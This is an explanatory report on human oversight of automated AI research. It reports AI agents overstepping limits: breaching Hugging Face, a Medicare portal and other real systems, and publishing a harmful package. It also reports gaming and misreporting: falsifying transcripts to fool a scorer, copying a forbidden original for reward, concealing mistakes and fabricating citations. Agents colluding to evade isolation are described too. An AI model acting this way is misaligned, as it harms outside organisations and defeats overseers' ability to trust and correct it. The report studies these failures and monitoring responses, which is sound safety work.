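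Nobody has measured where such a threshold lies, and understanding might decline gradually without one. The level of understanding a person needs surely depends on the task. The lead might understand a filter's purpose well enough to reject a bad rule, but not its code well enough to find a bug. The proposal is still useful because it treats understanding as something to test separately from approval. Lin and colleagues suggest periodically checking whether people can explain the work without AI help, and having the organisation take corrective action when they cannot.

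Bodkin and colleagues collected several statements from researchers at frontier developers who describe being close to this point. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI wrote that he barely looked at raw code any more and that his colleagues were coming to depend on models "even to perceive the world". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, wrote that staff had no real choice but to ask another copy of Astra to read what Astra had produced. He thought that "people were reading the code" only one or one and a half model generations earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything broke and they realised "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

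These are informal remarks by three people, quoted in a paper that argues for more human understanding. They do not show how common the experience is, and other teams may still read their code closely. But they suggest that lack of time and lack of understanding reinforce each other. The team in the earlier example has 80 hours a week for review. If its reviewers are out of practice and need 45 minutes for a proper review instead of 30, they can review 107 changes a week instead of 160. They then read less code and get even less practice.

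### More automatic approval and more interruptions

People may also approve fewer actions because they have found a better way to supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action. Users can turn these requests off and still interrupt it at any time.

People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of them, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, on about 9% of turns (the stretch of work between one instruction and the next pause), compared with about 5% for new users.

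Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users avoid approval fatigue and can save their attention for when it is needed. Users most often interrupted to correct Claude or supply missing technical information (32% of cases), which suggests that many of them were following the substance of the work. Anthropic concludes that requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily improving safety.

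The figures have other possible explanations, some of which Anthropic raises itself. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Some of the increase in automatic approval may only reflect users changing a default setting they disliked. The data also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the study's publication in February was an unusually heavy user and may have worked differently from the start.

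The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, concluding that experienced users grant agents more freedom but "don't intervene much more often". Both readings fit the study's figures, in which experienced users interrupt nine of every 100 turns and new users five. The study does not show how many of the remaining turns needed an interruption, so it cannot show which group supervises better.

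Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 to 3.3 times in December. Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so they may well have had less to correct. These figures are per session rather than per turn, and they track a changing product rather than users gaining experience. Even so, the staff resemble the people who run AI research pipelines more than the average customer does, and their data don't show people stepping in more as they hand over more.

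Harder work also seemed to get less human involvement. In Anthropic's data on agents its customers had built, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them. Claude classified the actions and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when there was none, so the true figures may be lower.

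Agents can direct some of a reviewer's attention to the right places by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Such questions would help a reviewer who has time for only a few a day, but they cannot help when an agent misunderstands something without doubting its reading, as when it mistakes the repetition in song lyrics for boilerplate.

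Monitoring also suits ordinary programming better than research. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, short enough for somebody to watch, and a programmer can test the result before releasing it. Anthropic notes that the change in supervision may be slower, or take a different form, in fields where checking the work requires as much expertise as doing it. Judging whether an experiment was a fair test often requires that much expertise. A researcher running four agents at once, as most at OpenAI did by October, also cannot watch them all.

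Anthropic agrees with Mitchell and colleagues that asking people to approve every step works badly. They disagree about whether people who no longer follow each step can still recognise when to intervene. Anthropic's users apparently can, at least some of the time. But many of its experienced users presumably learned to program before agents wrote most of the code, so their record is a poor guide to how well people who learn alongside agents will supervise those agents.

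## What has gone wrong when agents worked unwatched?

In 2026, agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic got into real computer systems unrelated to their assigned work. Most of the best-documented incidents happened during security tests rather than ordinary research, and several began with human errors in setting up the tests. The companies have since published dates and records that show who noticed the agents, how long it took and how much anyone could work out afterwards.

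### The Hugging Face incident

In July, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The test gives each agent a practice target in an isolated environment. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do without them. OpenAI says that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that some of these may be impossible.

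Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they believed it would reject answers they had got by cheating. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built a check for this.

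OpenAI had several chances to intervene before the attack:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop.
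- On 5 July, after a shared service had crashed, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service, and security tests resumed on 7 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on. In June, an alert led staff to investigate and identify the right test, but they let the test continue. More alerts alone would therefore not necessarily have prevented the attack.

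Agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July and stayed active there until 13 July. Hugging Face caught and contained the attack on its own. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data.

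On 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised another alert. Staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours later, and in the meantime agents gained further access to OpenAI's own infrastructure. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. Nine days had passed since the agents first entered Hugging Face's production systems. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring never alerted the researchers running the test.

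### Working out what the agents had done

The agents' logs from this incident were detailed enough to audit, but there were far too many for people to read.

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that sent them. From this they estimated that the transcripts covered slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. Hugging Face separately reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from its side of the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

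The investigators handed much of their analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They used about $400,000 of computing, and the agents produced well over a thousand pages. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when it drew a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to accept the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing, so their summaries may have made its behaviour sound more innocent than it was. METR saw no sign that the reviewing agents had lied but was not confident that it would have noticed.

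The records were not fully reliable either, because agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as experiments in deceiving the scorer. METR found only small, obvious falsifications and considered more ambitious tampering unlikely. The investigators also had to trust agents for parts of what they learned, and METR thought that people could not have completed a similar investigation in the same time without AI.

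The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's response was adequate. METR has said a full inquiry into such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

During one of the training runs behind the main model, OpenAI's agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks, and automated graders sometimes rewarded them for it. In one task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original obtained the original, copied it and earned the reward. OpenAI found the trend only after the attack, when it reviewed the agents' reasoning.

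OpenAI has since started a much larger review. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reports that the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data and expects this to take months.

### Incidents that stayed hidden for months

Anthropic started checking its own security tests two days after OpenAI's announcement of 21 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude got into the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that everything was simulated and that Claude had no internet access, but it did have access because of a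 misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

Claude therefore mistook real systems for part of the exercise, at least at first. In all four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real, but this did not make it stop the attack. It reached a database containing several hundred rows of an organisation's data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 wrote that publishing a harmful software package would be wrong if the internet were real, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation and published it. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the third case, an internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

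The models had expressed these doubts in their written reasoning, so anyone following the runs could have seen them. But the incidents involved only six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, and a person who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. Anthropic already had the evidence but did not look for it until OpenAI disclosed its own incident. Once Anthropic searched specifically for signs of internet access, it found all three cases by the following day. The two affected organisations that it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

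The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent also bypassed controls on an Australian government statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It opened non-public files, though nobody found patient records among them. This happened in June but wasn't discovered until August, and the government wasn't told until September.

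A more recent case involved an agent that neither company was running. WorkOS, which sells infrastructure to software developers, noticed on 30 October that somebody was retrieving an unusual number of customer records from an internal sales tool. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) reports that a security researcher later came forward to say an agent had escaped from a test. The explanation rests largely on the researcher's account.

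| Incident | First known access | Traced to a particular operator's agent | Delay | How the affected organisation found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | Detected the attack itself |
| Medicare portal | June | August | 1 to 3 months | Received notice in September |
| Anthropic's tests (earliest case) | April | 24 July | 12 to 16 weeks | Anthropic sent notices on 27 July |
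| WorkOS | 25 October | By 6 November | Up to 12 days | Detected the activity itself |

The two shortest delays occurred when the affected organisation noticed the intrusion. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that developers may learn what their own agents have done sooner when somebody else alerts them. The table also omits undiscovered incidents, so it can't show how long such delays usually last. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection drawn mostly from companies' public reports, warns that much more severe incidents may have gone unreported or uncaught.

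### Hidden mistakes and unauthorised posts

In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents from the previous six months. Scripps News reports that models concealed mistakes, fabricated a citation, sought credentials they were not authorised to have, uploaded files to the public internet and communicated between environments meant to be separate. The concealed mistakes and the fabricated citation are especially relevant to automated research because they can make a report look sound without triggering a security alert.

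Unauthorised work can also spread into other people's research. In July, OpenAI described a model that had submitted code to a public project without the company's approval while working on an AI research task. The project was the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to the newsletter thezvi, six successive record-breaking entries used the code. The newsletter adds that OpenAI's models had mostly left their test environments to announce finished work, which made them easy to notice. Agents that left for other reasons might escape attention.

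Outside researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective discovered another case when they found roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not publicly disclosed this. The company promised a framework for reporting such incidents, which it published alongside the six September disclosures. The framework is voluntary, and Fortune (2026) reports that some safety researchers doubt it will be enough.

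### Pauses and new monitoring

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the attack. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything using the main model's family was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still running and stopped it. The company also ended all training and use of the main model, which it had never intended to release.

A broader pause became public in August. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models. Forlini (2026) reported the pause and new security measures in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. According to tbreak, the company initially gave no restart date for its largest planned training run.

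Before the attack, OpenAI had monitored agents' reasoning mainly in internal coding rather than in research workloads such as ExploitGym. The expanded monitoring comes with new rules for staff who receive alerts. OpenAI aims to notify them within 30 minutes of the system flagging something, and they are supposed to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A flagged agent should therefore keep working for at most about an hour unless staff find the alert false. Pausing is also now the default when staff are unsure, which might have changed the decision of 27 June.

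OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI ran the test itself, on an incident it already understood. The next incident may look different, and the agents involved may be harder to monitor. According to Fortune, OpenAI found that the written reasoning of its later model Astra reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

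Anthropic stopped all its security tests on 23 July, the day it began its review. It plans to monitor transcripts continuously and to do more rigorous checks on the companies that supply its test environments. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written summary, also mentions a temporary halt in training and organisational changes.

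### Would human approval have prevented these incidents?

These incidents are poor evidence of how often agents misbehave in everyday research, because security tests ask agents to break into things, usually without the safeguards that customers' agents have. OpenAI later found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise other systems during ExploitGym when they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. Anthropic considers its own three cases closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values. If so, carefully checking the internet connection before each test might have prevented them, even with nobody watching the agents. But OpenAI has described a separate incident in a test where the UK government's AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access.

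Nobody has shown that requiring a person to approve each step would have stopped the attacks. Anthropic and Irregular both believed that the tests had no internet access. A reviewer who shared that belief could have approved an attack on a real company, since attacking a company was the assignment. Reviewing the 17,000 events that Hugging Face reconstructed would also have taken more than 280 hours at one minute each. But work that waits for approval cannot run unattended through a weekend, and a single refusal at the right moment might have been enough. For example, a request to enter Hugging Face's production systems should have been easy to refuse.

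An incident at Meta in March shows how a person can be involved and still miss an agent's error. An employee asked an internal agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted its answer on an internal forum without the employee's approval. Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong. For almost two hours, engineers could see sensitive company and user data they had no permission to view, according to Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*. Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data and that the engineer who followed the advice could have avoided the problem by making other checks. Requiring approval before the agent posted would have helped only if the first employee had spotted the error that the second missed.

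## Could lost oversight become hard to regain?

OpenAI and Anthropic responded to the 2026 incidents by stopping agents and changing their monitoring and tests. These measures work as long as people can find a fault, know how to repair it and have a sound model to return to. Some researchers argue that automated research could gradually take away all three. No developer has reported this, and much of the argument is still untested.

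### How one model's flaw could reach the next

The argument has five steps:

1. Agents running on the current model do much of the work on its successor. They write training code, filter data, supply some of the rewards and test the result.
2. If the current model has a flaw, this work can pass the flaw on.
3. The successor then becomes the new builder and checker, so the next round of checks may have the same blind spot.
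4. Meanwhile, people see less of the work and get less practice at repairing it.
5. Each model is more capable than the last, so an inherited flaw can do more damage and may be harder to remove.

Suppose a model rates confident answers slightly higher than correct ones. Its developer uses it to grade practice answers while training the next model, which learns to sound confident because confident answers are rewarded. That model then grades answers for its successor and also approves agents' confident reports too readily, although nobody has sabotaged anything and every step looks normal.

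*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes a more dangerous version, a "misalignment cycle", in which a misaligned model (one with goals its developers did not intend) corrupts the training data or sabotages the tests that would reveal the problem. The paper's diagram of the cycle is explicitly illustrative and does not record an actual event.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) also warns that misaligned systems could "poison" their successors, and that people who withdraw from research could lose both the chance to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. The paper was published in September, and its authors include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They signed in a personal capacity,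 according to Infocom.

Alignment could also erode without any single serious flaw. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a population of AI systems after people stop penalising the misaligned ones. In one example, alignment reduces a system's growth by 5% in each AI generation, and 50 AI generations pass in one human generation. The ratio of aligned to misaligned systems then falls to about 8% of its starting level (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077). The 5% is an assumption, and AI companies choose their models more deliberately than natural selection does, but the calculation shows how a small, steady disadvantage can add up.

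### Relying on summaries

People can already read only a little of what agents write, and that share could shrink further. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) imagines 10,000 agents that each produce 1,000 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one), or nearly a trillion tokens a day in total. A thousand researchers, each reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week, would average fewer than 90 million words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth of that output. If the number of agents grows in line with the world's AI computing capacity, Lermen estimates that the same researchers could read only about one millionth by 2030.

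Real agents would not all write at full speed all day, but even at a hundredth of that output, they would produce about a hundred times more than the thousand researchers could read. People would have to rely on summaries by other AI systems. If the agents did write at full speed, the summaries would have to be about 10,000 times shorter than the originals, which would reduce a 100,000-word book to about ten words.

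A very short summary can be enough, since managers don't read everything their human colleagues write either. But the summariser selects what to leave out, and if it shares a flaw with the model that did the work, it may leave out the evidence of that flaw.

Anthropic already uses AI to filter and summarise the few monitoring records that people review. Pistillo and colleagues infer from the company's figures that people see at most about one in a million transcripts from its most-used internal platform. They report that Anthropic had not extensively evaluated the summaries or the human review that follows. These figures cover safety monitoring rather than ordinary reviews of research.

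Automated research could also make models' reasoning harder to read. Many monitors depend on a model's written reasoning, but researchers are developing models that reason partly in internal numbers instead of words. Lermen points out that an automated researcher might adopt such a method simply to make models more efficient. The developer would then have to give up the efficiency gain to get readable reasoning back.

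### Ten generations of models

Small gaps in checking add up over generations of models. Suppose, as an invented example, that each generation has a 5% chance of acquiring a new serious flaw, and checks catch 80% of these flaws. Each generation then has a 1% chance of a new flaw that nobody catches (0.05 × 0.2). After ten generations, the chance that at least one flaw has gone uncaught is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. If checks catch only 40% of flaws, the chance rises to 3% per generation and about 26% over ten generations.

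This calculation depends on four assumptions:

- **The chance of a new flaw stays at 5%.** Better models might make fewer mistakes, or make mistakes that are harder to see.
- **The checks stay equally good.** They could get worse as people lose practice, or better as AI reviewers improve.
- **Each generation's luck is independent.** If all ten models came from the same recipe, they might share one flaw. A missed flaw would then be less likely overall, but it would be in every model.
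- **A missed flaw passes to every later model, and nobody finds it.** This is the most doubtful assumption, because developers often find old faults, and retraining may remove some by accident.

The last assumption makes a large difference. The table shows the probability that the tenth model contains at least one undetected flaw, both when missed flaws can't be found later and when every later generation brings another independent chance to find them. It also includes checks that steadily improve or decline.

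| Share of flaws that checks catch | No later chance | Fresh chance every generation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 80% to 98% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Stays at 80% | 10% | 1% |
| Falls from 80% to 35% | 19% | 7% |
| Stays at 40% | 26% | 7% |

If each of ten checks had an independent chance of catching a flaw from the first generation, the flaw would have to escape all ten. Regaining lost oversight therefore depends heavily on whether later checks are independent. An outside tester with different tools might catch a flaw that earlier checks missed, but a successor with its predecessor's blind spot would miss the same flaw however often it repeated the check.

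*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) offers some support for changing the checks over time. In its simulation, models passed traits to later models. No single safeguard stopped deceptive beliefs from taking over without badly reducing performance, but combining steadily better evaluators with tests that adapted to the models did. Because the populations were simulated, the result cannot show how often real models pass on their flaws.

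### Why going back could become harder

When developers find a serious flaw, they can normally return to an earlier model, retrain or pause. Lermen calls an alignment failure unrecoverable when none of these options remains. His extreme case is a system that is far more capable than people, hides its intentions and prevents its own replacement. Today's systems have not reached that point. After the Hugging Face attack, for instance, OpenAI ended all training and use of the main model involved.

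Less extreme obstacles could appear sooner. If a developer discovers a flaw in the sixth generation of a model, earlier generations may have it too, possibly back to the first. Retraining requires people who can build and check a model without relying on the agents they suspect. Pausing the agents also halts more research as they take over more of the work.

Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for people. In a ten-hour session, that would be eight hours of waiting. Halving the wait would cut the session to six hours, making it 1.7 times as fast. Removing the wait entirely would cut it to two hours, making it five times as fast. The last human steps are therefore the most tempting to remove and the most costly to restore. (A waiting session may not be delaying anything important, so the real gain could be much smaller.)

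Anthropic has written that once models help build their successors, an early advantage could grow into a lasting lead. A company that believes this has a strong reason not to pause before its rivals do.

Automation could also leave fewer people in a position to object. A company that needs thousands of researchers depends on their cooperation, and any of them can question a decision or refuse to help. If a few executives could run the same research with agents, they would face less resistance, even when they were wrong. Chan, Winter and colleagues similarly argue that automating important government functions could reduce the number of people whose support a leader needs to seize power. They add that poorly designed rules for slowing AI research could be abused, for example by a government that restrains every company except its favourite.

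If people inside the company don't raise objections, outsiders may be unable to make up for it. Toner and colleagues warn that faster research could widen the gap between the models companies use internally and those the public can examine.

### How much time would people have?

Chan, Winter and colleagues ask whether automated research could cause an intelligence explosion, in which AI compresses years of its own progress into months or less. The answer depends largely on *r*, roughly the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles. They assume that research is fully automated and that better software supports proportionally more automated researchers. Under these assumptions, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

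Existing estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. Using averages from this work, the paper calculates that each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and the ninth would last about two weeks. A month-long safety review would fit within the first doubling but would take about twice as long as the ninth.

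The estimates are very uncertain. In one area, the 90% interval for *r* runs from 0.38 to 2.7, and the intervals for two of the three areas include values below 1. The historical data come from years when computing power was also growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from hardware. The calculation also leaves out shortages of computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes. A large training run can take three months or more, too long for a two-week doubling, although developers can improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch.

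An explosion would make recovery much harder, but the basic argument doesn't depend on one. The ten generations in the example could take two years or twenty, and the flaws would add up in the same way. At the slower pace, people would have more time to find them.

### What the sceptics dispute

In May, Clark (2026) estimated in *Automating AI Research* that there was at least a 60% chance that AI research with no human involvement would arrive by the end of 2028. Others doubt that current progress points in this direction. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, saw Anthropic's report that Claude writes most of its code as evidence that the technology is helpful, not as a "great leap". He also doubted that the company's call for an option to slow down was genuine, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.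 Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology said the big AI companies were jumping on a "hype train".

Giansiracusa is right that a high share of AI-written code is weak evidence of self-improvement. But he said this in June, before Anthropic and OpenAI published broader measurements of delegated research. Those measurements show that people are still in charge of most decisions.

The companies' motives are a good reason to want outside evidence. Anthropic made its appeal days after filing confidentially for a stock market listing. But the concern extends beyond the companies' executives. Lermen cites interviews in which 20 of 25 leading AI researchers, from companies and universities, named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. The researchers disagreed about when it might happen.

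Giansiracusa also called a coordinated slowdown impossible. OpenAI's later pause shows that one company can stop some training for a few weeks, but not that rivals would stop together. If he is right about this, developers have even more reason to find flaws early, because they cannot count on a pause for more time.

At the expert workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, participants often talked past one another because they had different ideas about how automation works. The table lists four of these ideas and what each would probably mean for oversight.

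| Picture | How research develops | Probable effect on oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Agents take over more tasks and overcome each bottleneck, so progress keeps accelerating. | Human involvement and understanding fall towards zero. |
| Fizzle | Agents take over more tasks, but the gains are too small to drive further acceleration. | People may lose touch with the work but have time to recover. |
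| Amdahl's law | Tasks that agents cannot do limit the pace of the whole process. | People stay closely involved. |
| Expanding pie | Progress keeps requiring new kinds of human work. | People remain central, even if progress is fast. |

New evidence may not settle the matter. If a model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expect slow progress may see a basic limit, while those who expect fast progress may see a software problem that developers will soon fix. When agents take over another task, a sceptic can reply that the task was unusually easy to specify and score.

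The participants also disagreed about whether a system that excels at AI research would be equally capable in other fields. If it needed months of new data or physical experiments to learn each field, society would have time to respond before the system had large effects outside AI companies. They broadly agreed, however, that an explosion was possible and worth preparing for.

### Could automated safety research keep up?

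A more optimistic reply is that agents could improve oversight faster than they weaken it. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, describes two feedback loops. In one, capable AI helps build more capable AI, and in the other, it helps people learn to handle more capable AI safely. He fears that people would run out of time if AI sped up capabilities research while safety research continued at human speed, so he wants to automate safety research too.

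His intermediate goal is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that can safely do all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building it should be no harder than building a safe superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, and the MVP could then help with that harder task.

Carlsmith distinguishes handing research over to agents completely from having people evaluate it as agents produce it and step in when they find a problem. This second arrangement, known as human-on-the-loop oversight, lets people take back control only if they can still recognise bad research.

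Some research is much easier to evaluate than other research. Capabilities researchers can often check whether a score went up. Much alignment research resembles ordinary science, in which experts run experiments and test predictions. Conceptual questions, such as what it means for a system to be aligned, can't be tested this way, so people mostly have to think them through. Carlsmith would start by automating the experimental work, including experiments on oversight methods, and use the results to help evaluate the conceptual work.

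He thinks this has a real chance of succeeding but could plausibly fail. People might be unable to evaluate the research, AI systems might secretly undermine it, or developers might not give it enough time, staff and computing power.

Lermen expects automation to help capabilities research more than alignment research. A model cannot easily fake a high score in mathematics, but it may behave well on a safety test because it recognises the test. When Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs of such recognition in 29% of test transcripts, although the model mentioned it in only about 1%. Lermen also sees a circular problem, because automating alignment research safely requires a reliable AI overseer, and building one is a goal of that research. Carlsmith's plan partly avoids this problem by starting with work that people can check themselves.

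Chen and colleagues' agents reduced ten measurable kinds of bad behaviour, which supports this starting point. But the study did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. If later training undoes an improvement, the next generation could have the same flaw.

### What would favour each side?

Some evidence could still help to separate these views, especially if developers recorded where flaws came from and what happened after they fixed them.

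| What to observe | Would support the worry | Would support the optimistic replies |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of serious flaws | Many began several generations before anyone found them. | Developers catch most in the generation where they arise. |
| Repairs | Flaws return after later training, or only agents can explain the fix. | Repairs last, and people can explain why they work. |
| Safety research | Agents raise benchmark scores but find little that works elsewhere. | Agents develop checks that catch more flaws in independent trials. |
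| Human work | Agents take over choosing problems and judging results. | Researchers keep finding new work that agents cannot do. |
| Pace of progress | Software improves faster and faster even when computing power grows slowly. | Progress slows when computing power or data run short. |

Evidence that AI can take over human research work may come late. Toner and colleagues rank research skills in four levels, from lowest to highest: engineering, running experiments, proposing ideas and setting strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, and warn that there may be little sign of progress on them until shortly before full automation. As a partial solution, they suggest measuring how long agents take to advance through each of the lower levels.

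## Where should human checkpoints go?

A checkpoint is a validation step reserved for a person with the authority to stop the work. Reviewers can't read everything that agents produce, so the developer has to choose which decisions wait for a person. The best places for checkpoints are just before decisions that are hard to reverse, because the developer has the best chance of removing a flaw before other work depends on it. This holds only if the person can see enough to tell a good decision from a bad one.

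### Six decisions that could wait for a person

A specification is short, so approving it takes little time. The person needs to see what problem the team wants to solve, what the solution must not damage, and some examples of both. In the boilerplate example, somebody who asked for ten repetitive pages that the filter should keep might have thought of song lyrics before any agent wrote code. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied how people direct research agents in creating benchmarks and found that people still played a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. Examples need care, because agents may treat them as instructions. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), researchers gave an agent five possible directions partway through a project, and its later hypotheses included adaptations of all five.

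The person should next review the experiment's design, including what the agent will compare, what result would count against the idea, how many variants it may try and which data it will keep back for a final test. They should also check that the plan is feasible. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a research idea through 23 stages to a finished paper. In one project, human guidance cut an experiment from 240 combinations of settings to a manageable 60.

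Before accepting a result, a person needs to see the individual measurements and the number of attempts as well as the summary. When Liu and colleagues' system worked without human help, it compared eight ways of estimating how well a model will perform on new data, and all eight showed exactly zero bias. The system still wrote a complete paper, and its automatic check passed the zeros because the experiment had produced them. A person who saw the eight identical results side by side would have suspected that the experiment was broken.

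A sound result may still not belong in the training recipe. To decide whether to add it, the reviewer needs results from models of several sizes, since AutoData's small gains had disappeared by the largest size tested. They also need examples of what the change removes or rewards, and a way to undo it.

The person approving a large training run needs to review all the accepted changes together, because changes that passed separate tests may interfere with one another. They also need to know the expected cost, the conditions for stopping the run, and who will be on duty to stop it.

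The last decision is whether the company's own staff and agents may use the new model. The person who decides should see the model's test results, its known faults, the systems it will be able to access and a plan for withdrawing it. Some of the test results should come from evaluators that the agents who built the model could not influence. This check matters most if the model will help build its successor.

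### Why late repairs cost more

Suppose the boilerplate filter discards song lyrics and the team wants them back. The table gives invented costs of noticing the mistake at different times.

| When the team notices | What it has to do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the specification | Rewrite a sentence | $100 |
| Approving the design | Revise the rule and the plan | $500 |
| Accepting the result | Rewrite the code and repeat the small experiments | $5,000 |
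| After a medium-sized training run | Repeat the training run as well | $50,000 |
| After a large training run | Repeat a much bigger run | $5 million |

Before training, anyone can restore the file of lyrics. Afterwards, their absence has affected billions of the model's parameters, and nobody can identify which ones to change. The team could train the finished model on some lyrics, but this might disturb its other abilities, so the team would have to retest them all. If agents have already used the model, the team may also need to trace the code it wrote and the work it approved.

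Early reviews also involve less reading. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, model an agent that builds something in stages while a person reviews it a fixed number of times. Each review brings the agent back in line with what the person wants, but the agent then gradually drifts away. If every review takes the same effort, the best schedule spaces the reviews almost evenly. If reviews take more effort as the work gets longer, the gaps between them should stay the same or grow, which puts more reviews near the start.

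They tested this by having an agent build ten web pages, each in ten stages with three reviews. They measured the burden of each review by its stage number, so reviews at stages 1, 3 and 6 had a total burden of 10.

| Stages reviewed | Review cost | Average quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 6.2 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 10 | 7.7 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 14 | 7.0 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 7.6 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 24 | 6.6 |

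Late reviews required the most reading and achieved less than most of the other schedules, though the difference between 7.7 and 7.6 is too small to mean much. In a second test, on summaries of earlier research for 40 papers, all five schedules with reviews scored between 4.9 and 5.1, compared with 3.9 for no review. The timing of reviews therefore mainly affected how much there was to read. In both tests, an AI model took the place of the human reviewer, and it doesn't get tired or bored as a person would.

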